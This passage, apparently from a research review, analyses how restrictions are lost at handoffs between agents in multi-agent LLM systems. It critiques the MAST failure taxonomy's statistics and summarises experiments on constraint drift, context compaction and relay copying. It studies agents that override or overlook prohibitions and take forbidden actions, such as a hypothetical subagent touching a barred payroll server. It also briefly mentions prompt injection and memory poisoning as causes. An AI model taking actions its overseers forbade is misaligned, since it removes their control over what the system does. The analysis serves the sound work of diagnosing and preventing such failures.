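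In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested MAST on 50 randomly chosen failures from public software projects and judged that it could not express 39. Their collection includes many tool and infrastructure failures, which MAST was never meant to classify. They found MAST more precise than their own 65 types on coordination between agents. The missing label for handoffs is therefore a gap in the area MAST covers best.

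### Five causes of one trespass

Suppose the subagent examining the staff portal follows the portal's data connection and touches the payroll server, although the firm had clearly told the orchestrator not to allow this. At least five different sequences of events could have led to this.

| What happened to the restriction | Evidence in the trace | Likely MAST labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator never sent it | The orchestrator's input includes it, but the brief does not | 2.4 for the orchestrator; 1.1 if judged by the firm's task |
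| The orchestrator weakened it | The brief mentions it as a preference or a caution | 1.1 if judged by the firm's task; nothing specific for the weakening |
| The software cut it from the subagent's context | The brief includes it, but the subagent's input just before the action does not | 1.4, read broadly, and 1.1 |
| The subagent overlooked it | The input just before the action includes it, but the subagent's reasoning never mentions it | 1.1, possibly 2.5 |
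| The subagent understood and overrode it | The input includes it, and the reasoning discusses it before the action | 1.1, possibly 2.6 |

An annotator who judges the run against the firm's original task would mark 1.1 in all five cases. That label records the trespass accurately but doesn't show a developer where to look for the cause.

The brief would look the same whether the orchestrator withheld the restriction or the software had already cut the firm's instructions from the orchestrator's context. In the second case, the orchestrator had nothing to pass on, and 1.4 fits better than 2.4. To tell the two apart, you need to know what was in the orchestrator's context window when it wrote the brief.

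It is easier to miss that a restriction has been weakened, because a search of the brief for "payroll" would still find it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish information that remains available from information that still controls what an agent may do. In their opening example, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sharing a vendor summary and correctly treats this as a reason to stop. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests that the summary be sent anyway.

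Sun and colleagues can attribute that failure to the handoff because they recorded the review, the handoff and the action separately. An annotator who saw only the final action would conclude that the agent knew about the missing approval and ignored it. For the payroll server, a useful test is whether a subagent could follow the brief to the letter and still touch the machine. It could if the brief said "Avoid the payroll server where practical."

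Restrictions also disappear inside a single agent's context. When a session approaches the size limit, the software may replace the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary dropped the user's limit on an email task and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam messages. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) says restrictions are especially vulnerable because an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the context if the summary omits it.

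*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of only 17% of user constraints on the test suite from *Lost in Context Compaction*. Extracting the constraints separately and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them. Compaction need not involve a second agent, but it resembles an orchestrator writing a brief, since both replace a long text with a short one.

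A rule can also remain in the context window and have no effect. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes constraints that compaction deletes from constraints that an agent neglects as the conversation grows. An investigator could tell which happened by checking whether the rule was in the subagent's exact input at the step before it touched the server. TraceElephant stores this kind of input.

The label for an overlooked restriction also depends on where the developer put it, even if the subagent behaves the same way in every case. If the restriction was in the brief, 1.1 is the natural label, though 2.5 is arguable because the brief came from another agent. If it was in the subagent's standing role description, 1.2 applies.

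Overlooking a restriction and overriding it are probably the hardest pair to tell apart. If the subagent wrote that the payroll server was off limits and then touched it without explanation, 2.6 fits. If it argued that a quick look didn't count, its reasoning matched its action, and 2.6 doesn't apply. If it never mentioned the restriction, its output is even less informative, because a model may not write down every consideration that affected its choice. An investigator could replay the step with the restriction placed prominently at the end of the input. If the subagent then stayed away from the server, it had more likely overlooked the rule than rejected it.

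An attacker may also cause these failures. Solomon and colleagues associate disobeyed specifications (1.1) with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. They associate lost history (1.4) with poisoned memory and false information, as well as ordinary model error. The MAST labels alone would not show whether a failure came from an attack or an accident.

### Faults of design or faults of the model

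Cemri and colleagues classify 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 as system design issues, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST. They compare multi-agent systems to organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. They also report experiments that changed the system's design but kept the same model.

In the best known of these, ChatDev completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25%) at first, 11 (34.4%) with revised role prompts, and 13 (40.6%) after the researchers reorganised the workflow so that work continued until the technology officer was satisfied or a limit was reached. A gain of three or even five programs could easily be luck. The revised prompts also told the tester to look for edge cases, so the chief executive's new authority may not explain the three extra programs.

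The AG2 results are more reliable because they are based on 200 mathematics exercises and six repetitions. With GPT-4o, a redesign with three specialised agents raised accuracy from 84.25% to 88.83%. With GPT-4, the same redesign raised it from 84.75% to 85.5%, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant. The benefit of the redesign therefore depended on the model.

An improvement after a redesign doesn't prove that the old design caused the failures. For example, a reviewer can catch a programmer's mistakes even though the lack of a reviewer didn't cause them.

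The obvious objection is that 1.1 includes plain failure to follow instructions. The second Wordle request was explicit and the programmer apparently had it, but the program still used a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues reply that a well-designed system should be able to interpret a high-level objective from brief but clear input. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but as an account of causes it makes almost any disobedience a design fault, because one can always imagine a design that would have prevented it. They also say they concentrated on failure patterns that better design could improve, so it isn't surprising that design looks important in their list.

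Their own data suggest that the model matters a great deal. With MetaGPT's design held constant, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contrast is larger between two open models that each completed 100 runs in each system. With Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters), o1 marked disobeyed task specifications (1.1) in 35 ChatDev runs and 12 MetaGPT runs. With CodeLlama (7 billion), it marked them in 76 and 94. Disobedience was therefore much less common in MetaGPT than in ChatDev for the stronger model, but more common for the weaker one. It would be hard to divide the blame between design and model from these numbers, because the effect of each depends on the other.

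Lost history (1.4) varied even more. Qwen2.5-Coder had one case in its 200 runs and CodeLlama had 69. Both models ran in the same two systems, so if most cases came from the surrounding software truncating the conversation, the large difference would need explaining. Perhaps CodeLlama ran out of context sooner, or failed to use text that was still in its context.

The correlations do not settle whether the failure modes are distinct. Correlations between the three broad categories range from 0.17 to 0.32, which Cemri and colleagues take as evidence that the categories describe distinct aspects of failure. But correlations between individual modes reach 0.63. If two modes each appeared in 20% of traces and had a correlation of 0.63, the second would appear in about 70% of the traces with the first and only about 7% of those without it.

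A correlation like that could arise because one fault leads to the other, a design flaw produces both, or the annotator confuses them. Pooling runs from different models could also produce it. CodeLlama had more faults than Qwen2.5-Coder in nearly every mode, so combining their runs would make many modes correlate even if the modes were unrelated within each model's runs. The low correlations between categories also fit either view, since a weak model might disobey instructions in one run and check its work badly in another.

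Later evidence is similarly mixed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and counted 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash. Yet it recommends an architectural fix, which is to move record-keeping, checking and the decision to stop from the model into ordinary code. The finding and the recommendation can both be right, because the model affects how often an agent repeats itself, but a program that counts the steps can stop it whichever model is running.

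Li and colleagues separate cause from remedy in a similar case. When an agent keeps retrying a failed tool call despite the error message, they attribute the failure to the agent but recommend retry limits and monitoring. When a valid request fails because an outside service has changed, they attribute the failure to the agent's surroundings. Pairs of human annotators agreed reasonably well on this attribution, with a kappa of 0.71 on 150 software failures and 0.79 on 80 from the literature. However, this attribution does not distinguish a weak model from a badly written prompt, because both can appear as agent behaviour.

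The right fix for the payroll server case depends on which of the five causes was at work. If the restriction never reached the subagent, or reached it only as a suggestion, a more obedient subagent would not help much, because it would still follow the brief it had. A more capable orchestrator might write a better brief, but a developer could instead have software copy the firm's restrictions into every brief unchanged. If the subagent had the full restriction but overlooked or overrode it, copying would not help. The developer would then need a model that follows instructions more reliably, or access settings that block the subagent from the payroll server.

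## What the published failure percentages measure

A developer who knew how often each of these five causes occurs could decide which fix to try first. The obvious place to look is the percentages that Cemri and colleagues publish with the MAST failure modes. The current version of their paper gives these:

| Category | Failure modes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 1.1 disobey task specification 11.8%; 1.2 disobey role specification 1.5%; 1.3 step repetition 15.7%; 1.4 loss of conversation history 2.8%; 1.5 unaware of termination conditions 12.4% | 44.2% |
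| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 conversation reset 2.2%; 2.2 fail to ask for clarification 6.8%; 2.3 task derailment 7.4%; 2.4 information withholding 0.85%; 2.5 ignored other agent's input 1.9%; 2.6 reasoning-action mismatch 13.2% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 3.1 premature termination 6.2%; 3.2 no or incomplete verification 8.2%; 3.3 incorrect verification 9.1% | 23.5% |

Each of these 14 figures is a label share, the fraction of all the failure labels in the dataset that belong to one mode. Together they add up to 100.05, which is 100 allowing for rounding. Percentages of runs could add up to far more than 100, because a run can have several faults. The 11.8% therefore doesn't mean that about one run in nine disobeyed its specification. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a study of automatic checks on handoffs, correctly calls the three totals "category shares".

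The earlier version of the paper, which used fewer traces, has different label shares. Information withholding (2.4) was 1.66%, about twice the current figure, and failure to ask for clarification (2.2) was 11.65%. Ignoring another agent's input (2.5) was 0.17%, less than a tenth of the current figure. Because the collection of runs changed, comparing figures across the two versions doesn't show whether agents got better at sharing information or worse at using each other's input.

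### Labels, runs and handoffs

To estimate a risk, a developer usually wants the per-run rate, the fraction of runs in which a fault appears at least once. Suppose an annotator has gone through $N$ runs, and let $x_{rm}$ be 1 if the annotator marked mode $m$ in run $r$ and 0 if not. The label share $s_m$ and the per-run rate $p_m$ are

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_r x_{rm}}{\sum_r \sum_k x_{rk}}, \qquad p_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r x_{rm}$$

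so $p_m = \bar{L}\,s_m$, where $\bar{L}$ is the average number of labels per run. Without $\bar{L}$, a label share tells you nothing about how many runs had the fault.

Label shares also give more weight to runs with many faults. In *MAD*, the released dataset, one ChatDev run is marked for at least nine of the 14 modes, and the next run in the file is marked for none of the first twelve. The first run counts at least nine times as much in the label shares as a run with one mark.

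The runs with open models that Cemri and colleagues added, 100 for each combination of system and model, are enough to work out both rates:

| System and model | Runs with 1.1 (of 100) | Labels of all kinds | Label share of 1.1 | Runs with 1.4 | Runs with 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | 35 | 293 | 11.9% | 1 | 0 |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | 12 | 213 | 5.6% | 0 | 0 |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 76 | 801 | 9.5% | 46 | 2 |
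| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 94 | 580 | 16.2% | 23 | 0 |

In ChatDev, CodeLlama disobeyed the task in more than twice as many runs as Qwen2.5-Coder, but disobedience made up a smaller share of CodeLlama's failure labels because it had so many other faults. Someone who saw only the label shares would conclude that CodeLlama followed specifications better. In MetaGPT, CodeLlama disobeyed the task in 94% of runs, but disobedience made up only 16.2% of its labels.

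Lost history (1.4) ranges from 0 to 46 runs in 100. Information withholding appeared twice in 400 runs. A count of zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if the annotator misses nothing, so the zeros don't prove that withholding never happens.

The per-run rate for the whole dataset can be estimated only roughly. With GPT-4o, AG2 had between 2.2 and 3.1 labels per run, depending on the benchmark. If that were typical, a label share of 11.8% would mean that agents disobeyed the task specification in about 26% to 36% of runs. They would have lost history in 6% to 9% of runs and withheld information in 2% or 3%. But the 400 runs with open models averaged 4.7 labels each, and it isn't clear whether the headline shares include them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* describes a public copy with 1,242 traces, 400 fewer than the paper's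 total.

None of these percentages is a per-handoff rate, the fraction of handoffs at which something gets lost, which is needed to calculate how losses add up over several layers of delegation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each ChatDev run with Qwen2.5-Coder contained 20 handoffs, and that all 35 disobedient runs went wrong because a handoff dropped a requirement. Those runs would get the same label whether each had one bad handoff or 20, but the per-handoff rate would be 1.75% (35 of 2,000) in the first case and 35% (700 of 2,000) in the second.

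The uncertainty is larger than a factor of 20, because the assumption about causes is almost certainly false. The programmer who wrote a fixed word list for Wordle apparently had access to the requirement, so some of the 35 runs may have had no lossy handoff at all. Other handoffs may have dropped a requirement that the subagent happened to meet anyway, and those would not appear under 1.1. Some losses may also be recorded under unexpected labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared MAST labels with the origins of the errors and found five kinds of origin for incorrect verification (3.3) alone. In one, a verifier approved a solution to the wrong task after a corrupted handoff.

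### Runs that failed

Cemri and colleagues also report that between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system. The systems ran on different benchmarks, so their failure rates can't be used to rank them.

Multiplying the two kinds of figure gives a meaningless result, because one failed run can contribute several labels and a label doesn't establish what made the run fail. The figures therefore don't show that, in the worst system, disobeyed specifications caused 11.8% of an 86.7% failure rate, or failures in about one run in ten.

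*MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 labelled MAST runs whose outcomes it could check, and found that 183 had succeeded. Its counts also suggest that the labelled runs were not the ones used to calculate the published failure rates. None of the 223 HyperAgent runs succeeded, although no system in Cemri and colleagues' comparison failed more than 86.7% of the time. AG2 solved 44 of 223 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of mathematical word problems, but got about 84% right on the same benchmark in Cemri and colleagues' repair experiments. The MAST collection may contain an unusually large number of failures, or *MASIF* may have scored the answers more strictly. If the collection does contain too many failures, per-run rates calculated from it will overstate how common these faults are in ordinary use.

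Agents did not cause all the recorded failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that its annotators found 25 Magentic-One runs in which the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing annotations attributed 4 of these failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web.

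### Successful runs that disobeyed the specification

If the firm scores its security test by the list of weaknesses, a run can count as a success even though a subagent touched the payroll server against instructions. We should therefore expect some successful runs to include broken instructions.

Cemri and colleagues checked this for ChatDev and MetaGPT. They had o1 label the traces without telling it which runs had succeeded, a sensible precaution because knowing the outcome can sway an annotator. In ChatDev, o1 labeled 20.0% of successful runs and 25.0% of failed ones as disobeying the task specification. In MetaGPT, it labeled 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones that way, so the label was twice as common among successful runs.

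The samples behind these percentages are very small. ChatDev's rates are all multiples of 10% for successful runs and 5% for failed runs. MetaGPT's are multiples of one twelfth and one eighteenth. These rates fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT, each adding up to the 30 problems in the set. So the MetaGPT result is almost certainly 4 runs out of 12 against 3 out of 18. If o1 had marked one fewer successful run and one more failed run, the rates would have been 25% and 22%.

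The result still shows that a successful run can get the label, since one example is enough, but not that a third of successful runs broke a prohibition. The tasks were small programs with few prohibitions to break, and the requirement that o1 marked as violated could have been a minor feature of a game.

Cemri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about two other modes, information withholding (2.4) and unawareness of termination conditions (1.5), which they say appear almost exclusively in failed runs and are highly likely to derail a task. For information withholding, the evidence is one ChatDev run and one MetaGPT run. Because 20 of the 30 ChatDev runs and 18 of the 30 MetaGPT runs failed, two labels placed at random, one in each system, would both have landed on failed runs 40% of the time. Withholding important information may well be fatal, but these two runs are not enough to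 show it.

Thirty runs are too few to study a rare fault. Pitre and colleagues measured how many of their detailed labels appeared as they sampled more failed debates. They found 80.8% of the labels in 50 debates but needed 2,000 to find 99.2%, and poor information sharing was among the last to appear. They found 29 cases of it in 3,211 debates, and at that rate a sample of 30 would contain none about three times out of four.

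### How far the rates move

The label shares would matter more if they were stable from one system to another. They aren't even stable for one system with one model. Cemri and colleagues ran AG2 with GPT-4o on three benchmarks and counted labels per run:

| Benchmark | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (mathematical word problems) | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
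| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 |

System design issues make up 24% of the labels on the word problems and 39% on the competition problems. Harder tasks produced more labels overall. Cemri and colleagues write that the word problems had far fewer labels for inter-agent misalignment, but their table lists 1.33 per run, the highest of the three, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

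The effect of a system's design depends on the model. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had far fewer failure labels than ChatDev for system design and inter-agent misalignment, but considerably more for verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's fixed procedures keep its agents to their specifications, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more mistakes. The verification counts for Qwen2.5-Coder fit that explanation (130 in MetaGPT and 29 in ChatDev), but those for CodeLlama don't (137 in MetaGPT and 161 in ChatDev). A review phase may only help if the model doing the review is reasonably competent.

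Success rates vary just as much, depending on which programs the system has to write. The original ChatDev scored 25.0% on small programs and 89.6% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, so it failed 75% of the time on the first and about 10% on the second. The repairs that raised its score on small programs to 40.6% added less than two points on HumanEval.

A developer who chooses repairs by how many failure labels they remove can also end up with a less accurate system. Cemri and colleagues report that in both ChatDev and AG2, a new topology, meaning a new arrangement of which agent works after which, reduced the labels more than better prompts did. But with GPT-4, AG2 answered 89.75% of questions correctly with the better prompts and 85.5% with the new topology. With GPT-4o the two repairs were nearly level, at 89.0% and 88.83%.

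Even the direction of a result can depend on how one counts the runs. Elina built a program that compares each handoff with a fixed set of rules and can stop the run if the handoff breaks one. In her first results, a simulated hospital triage workflow scored 12.4% better with the checks. An audit then found that the scoring had treated any early stop as a prevented defect, even a false alarm. Of the 25 pairs of runs, she kept the 9 in which the checked run had finished or stopped for a verified defect, and found an improvement of 11.1%. When she instead counted every unexplained stop as failed work, the workflow scored 60.8% worse with the checks. She published the correction along with the old figures.

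### Labels on newer models

The MAST percentages come from models released between 2023 (CodeLlama) and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Papers published later may still use data from older models. *MASIF* appeared in October 2026, but its 1,048 MAST traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The best figures on newer models come from IT operations. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the MAST labels to 310 runs in which an agent had to find the cause of a simulated outage from logs and other records. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs and Kimi-K2 in 7%, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. With about 100 runs for each model, the gap between 24% and zero is too large to be due to chance. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had posted the main results in December 2025, so these models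 aren't the latest either.

Each run used a single agent and involved no brief, so these rates measure how well a model retains its own instructions. They don't measure what it would have passed on to another agent. The strongest of the three models never lost a restriction in these runs, which is encouraging for anyone worried that an orchestrator will lose one before it writes a brief.

Sebin and colleagues also found that disobeyed task specifications (1.1) were common in successful runs. The agents often departed from the required tool format or order of steps and still identified the right cause, so a failure coded 1.1 can be trivial.

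The division into fatal and harmless faults did not hold in the newer runs. On the small programming tasks, Cemri and colleagues had considered incorrect verification (3.3) non-fatal because it often appeared in successful runs. On the IT tasks, it was the strongest sign of failure, appearing in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues classify it as fatal in one part of their article and as recoverable in another.

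*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, from January 2026, reports MAST's own label shares as "prevalence rates across our trajectories" for all 14 modes, attributing them to agents working on the same IT benchmark. The figures are identical to the first decimal place, except that 0.85% has become 0.8%. Different agents on different tasks would not produce the same 14 numbers by coincidence, so the paper does not independently confirm MAST.

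The study's other results don't fit those numbers either. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs, 83% of Kimi-K2's and 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Sebin and colleagues, who appear to describe the same runs, report averages of 2.6, 4.7 and 5.3 labels per failed run. Dividing each model's percentage by its average shows that incorrect verification made up roughly 18% to 25% of the labels in failed runs, about two to three times the 9.1% in the list. Most likely, somebody reused the MAST diagram and captioned it wrongly.

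The study relies on this mistake when it claims that its new design eliminates the two categories that account for "over two-thirds of observed failures". That figure is the sum of MAST's 44.2% and 23.5%, which are shares of labels from other systems. The measured improvement in diagnosis is large and doesn't depend on this claim, but the list should not count as a replication of MAST.

Other recent studies use the MAST labels but count different things. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) looks only at failed runs and gives each one a primary failure mode. Percentages of this kind also add up to 100, but they are shares of failed runs. In *MAADBench* (2026), a program assigns a MAST mode to each failed action based on its error code, so the same mode can be counted many times in one run. It also adds a category for errors that an agent inherits from an earlier agent. A figure of 11.8% for mode 1.1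 would therefore mean something different in each of these studies.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that each model had its own typical pattern of failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that even the failure categories should come from the traces of the system being diagnosed, although it found MAST's general list a strong baseline. A percentage from ChatDev is a poor guide to how often a firm's own orchestrator drops the payroll prohibition. To measure that, the firm would have to count the briefs in its own traces that should have included the prohibition and check how many did.

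## Experiments on what survives a handoff

Checking real briefs is slow because someone has to work out what each one should have contained. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the content in advance and comparing every brief with it. Several experiments did this in 2026, and their results look contradictory at first. In one, repeated summarising weakened a restriction in 97% of cases. In another, a good model passed a message along six times and lost almost nothing.

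### A restriction that is mentioned but no longer binds

Sun and colleagues tested restrictions most directly. They invented office tasks that an agent must not complete yet. For example, the agent must not export customer data or share a document outside the company until the responsible person has approved it. Each task had a list of possible actions, including the forbidden one and a safe alternative such as requesting approval.

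Each episode used separate model calls for three jobs. A reviewer read the full policy and identified what was missing. A second call wrote the handoff, which consisted of a text, a recommended action and some status fields. An executor then chose an action after reading the goal and the handoff, but not the policy. The reviewer identified the problem correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, and the permissions never changed, so any errors arose at the handoff or after it.

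The researchers distinguish "semantic availability", which means the executor can still find a fact in the brief, from "operational preservation", which means the fact still blocks the forbidden action. The brief that described a missing approval as a formality kept that fact available to the executor, but the fact no longer blocked the action.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of loss over a whole run and calls it constraint drift. In this account, a restriction is in force when an agent acts if the agent has it available, it is attached to the authority the agent acts under, somebody can check the action's effect against it, and somebody can reconstruct afterwards why the action was allowed. Drift occurs when any of these four conditions weakens.

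They name five kinds of drift: in memory, in delegated authority, in the flow of information, in accountability, and in optimisation, where an agent succeeds at its task by relaxing a rule. For example, a subagent with permission to inspect some files might end up with permission to edit production settings. Their position paper uses examples to illustrate drift but does not report how often it occurs. Sun and colleagues cover a narrower range but report counts.

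To score a brief, Sun and colleagues break each restriction into four parts:

$$z = (s, q, o, f)$$

Here $s$ is the instruction to stop, $q$ the unmet condition, $o$ the person or role that can resolve it, and $f$ the safe alternative. A brief counts as weakened if it turns $s$ into a caveat, postpones it, omits it, or leaves out details the next agent needs. The model that wrote the brief supplied some of these judgements, and a program extracted the rest from the text.

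The table gives the main results for seven kinds of handoff:

| Handoff | What it did | Episodes | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct state | Passed the restriction on in full | 120 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | Left the approval for a later agent to deal with | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | Cited a similar case or an earlier exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
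| Plan assimilation | Put a plan or deadline before the restriction | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Kept repeating that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Multihop compression | Summarised over several simulated steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Schema-preserving compression | Summarised, but in a form meant to keep the key fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression weakened 70 of 72 restrictions, but only 23 of those episodes ended in a forbidden action. Ownership deferral weakened 92 of 120 restrictions, and 73 of those episodes did. The wording that replaces a restriction may matter more than how much of the restriction is missing. In one example of ownership deferral, an old note looked like an authorisation, which gave the executor a reason to go ahead. The compressed briefs gave less reason either to go ahead or to hold back, and 46% of them still named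 the safe alternative.

The definition of "weakened" is also broad. A brief counts as weakened if it contains a clear instruction to stop but omits the safe alternative, even though most executors would presumably stop. This helps explain how schema-preserving compression could weaken more than a quarter of the restrictions without leading to any forbidden actions. The 97.2% figure therefore probably overstates how often the restriction had no force left. Five other models judged 240 briefs without knowing which kind of handoff had produced them, and their majority agreed with the original scoring in 93% of the clear cases. So the scoring is consistent, but it measures how much the brief was damaged more than how likely the executor was to take a forbidden action.

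Models differed a lot. Across all conditions, including those that passed the restriction on in full, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of restrictions and never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro weakened 64.8% with its reasoning mode on and took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. With reasoning off, it weakened slightly more restrictions (70.4%) but took forbidden actions less often (43.1%). Reasoning evidently didn't prevent forbidden actions, perhaps because it started from a brief that already treated the restriction as unimportant.

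### How far the results carry over to real handoffs

The biggest limitation is that Sun and colleagues chose how each handoff would put pressure on the restriction. Their figures measure what happens when an agent writes a brief after hearing repeatedly that the risk is low, or with a deadline placed ahead of the prohibition, but not how often agents write briefs under those conditions in practice. A firm therefore can't read the 76.7% as the chance that its own orchestrator will weaken the rule about the payroll server.

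The executor's instructions matter almost as much. It had to treat the brief as authoritative, choose the safe alternative if the brief stated an explicit block, and carry on if it contained only a caveat. An executor that read "approval is a formality" and sent the document was partly following those instructions. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the brief, but a more suspicious executor would take fewer forbidden actions.

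In the conditions with 72 episodes, a single model response produced each "multihop" handoff by imagining a sequence of stages and then writing the final brief, so no separate agents received and rewrote one another's messages. The researchers also rebuilt the sequence of review, handoff and execution in two agent toolkits, AutoGen and LangGraph. Multihop compression weakened the restriction in all 16 episodes run there, and the executor took a forbidden action in 13 of them. The weakening matches the main result on the briefs, and forbidden actions were considerably more frequent than in the main result, but 16 episodes is a small sample.

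A further comparison tried increasingly severe summaries, with 48 episodes each:

| Summary | Simulated hops | Restriction weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light summary | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 2 | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed handoff | 3 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive multihop | 4 | 100% | 79.2% |

These results don't show how much of the damage came from the extra hops, because the summaries also differed in their fields and framing. The two longest also presented delivery as something everyone had agreed on.

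All the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions. The list included the forbidden action, which probably made the conflict easier to see. To respect a restriction, real agents first have to notice that it applies to what they are about to do.

### Repairing the brief or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor setups each, for 128 runs per variation. Without any repair, the executor recognised the restriction in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2% and reduced forbidden actions to zero.

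They also prevented most of the harm without changing the brief. Telling the executor to check whether it had visible authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, or 2 runs in 128. A stricter instruction reduced them to zero, as did the result of a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval. The briefs were as bad as before, with 95.3% still weakened. Anyone who looked only at the final actions would have concluded that the handoff worked, and a later agent that received the same brief without the check would have had no protection.

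A separate test with fresh handoffs shows which part of a restriction does the work. Each variation had 64 episodes:

| Part restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| The safe alternative | 10.9% |
| The instruction to stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Telling the executor that it had to stop helped a great deal, whereas telling it that an approval was missing helped little. This again shows the difference between information being available and information having force. Some of the effect must come from the executor's own instructions, which gave explicit blocks priority over caveats. Still, "Do not touch the payroll server" seems a better line in a brief than "The firm has not approved tests of the payroll server", even though a careful reader would act the same way on both.

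When the researchers restored the safe alternative, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action with it, so an executor could have avoided the forbidden action by following the new recommendation. That can't fully explain the drop in forbidden actions, because they also fell to zero in the replays where the researchers restored everything except the safe alternative.

Repairing a brief requires the original restriction, which the researchers had on file but a subagent with a defective brief lacks. An authorisation check avoids this problem only if the permissions are recorded outside the brief, or if the executor asks when the brief doesn't specify them.

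Li and colleagues propose keeping such a record as signed entries, one for each restriction, with a scope, a version, an expiry date and a test that software can run. Before any critical action, a program checks that the agent is working from the current version, that its delegated authority covers the action, that it may send any data involved to the intended destination, and that the action passes every restriction's test. The program blocks the action if any check fails, and logs every decision. A subagent whose brief omitted a restriction might still attempt a critical action that violates it, but the program would block the attempt.

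They prove that this works under two idealised conditions: every critical action goes through the program, and each test correctly captures what the restriction means. The first can be met through engineering. The second is also easy to meet for a rule that names one machine, but a rule about "anything a supplier owns" still requires knowing who owns what. The researchers call their proposal a blueprint and say that uncertain cases should go to a person or a safe test environment.

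### Copying a message six times

Zeng (2026) studied something closer to plain copying in *Faithful, Not Corrective*. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, about a software migration, an incident or a delivery. The first agent wrote out the whole brief again. Each later agent saw only the previous message and did the same, for six hops in all. After each hop, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

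With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, recall (the share of correct answers) after six hops was at least 0.973 in all five formats Zeng tried. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, recall ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, and the last message still contained about seven to ten of the twelve facts.

Zeng did not score prohibitions separately, although one of the formats has a field for them. The average recall of 0.973 could hide the frequent loss of a single fact. It means that messages lost about a third of a fact on average, so if every loss fell on the same fact, about a third of the messages would lack it.

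More reassuringly, when Zeng instructed the strong model to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact, recall after six hops was 1.000 across 100 briefs, so every prohibition in them must have survived. This is good evidence for availability, but it doesn't show that a subagent would have obeyed the prohibitions, because no agent in the experiment had to act.

The format made little difference with the strong model. The plain instruction matched JSON, a structured format with named fields, and used about a quarter fewer tokens. The format did matter with the weak model, whose recall with the plain instruction fell from 0.96 after the first hop to 0.82 after the sixth. With JSON, its recall started at 0.80 but fell only about 5 more points. The weak model had trouble putting the brief into JSON but much less trouble copying it afterwards. Zeng suggests that a strong model could write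 the first message in JSON and weaker ones could pass it on, but did not test this.

Zeng also gave the strong model extra work at each hop by asking which element of the handoff was most urgent and why. Its responses became 24% to 53% longer, but recall changed by no more than 1.8 points. The software removed this analysis before passing the message on, so the agent still only had to copy the handoff.

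In the last test, which used only the weak model, Zeng changed one person's name after the third hop and tracked the error through later hops. The wrong name survived to the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the correct name survived in 86% to 100% of otherwise identical chains. The agents copied the name they received, whether or not it was correct. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so no later agent could have noticed the mistake. The error caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

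A missing restriction would presumably stay missing in the same way.

### Copying and rewriting

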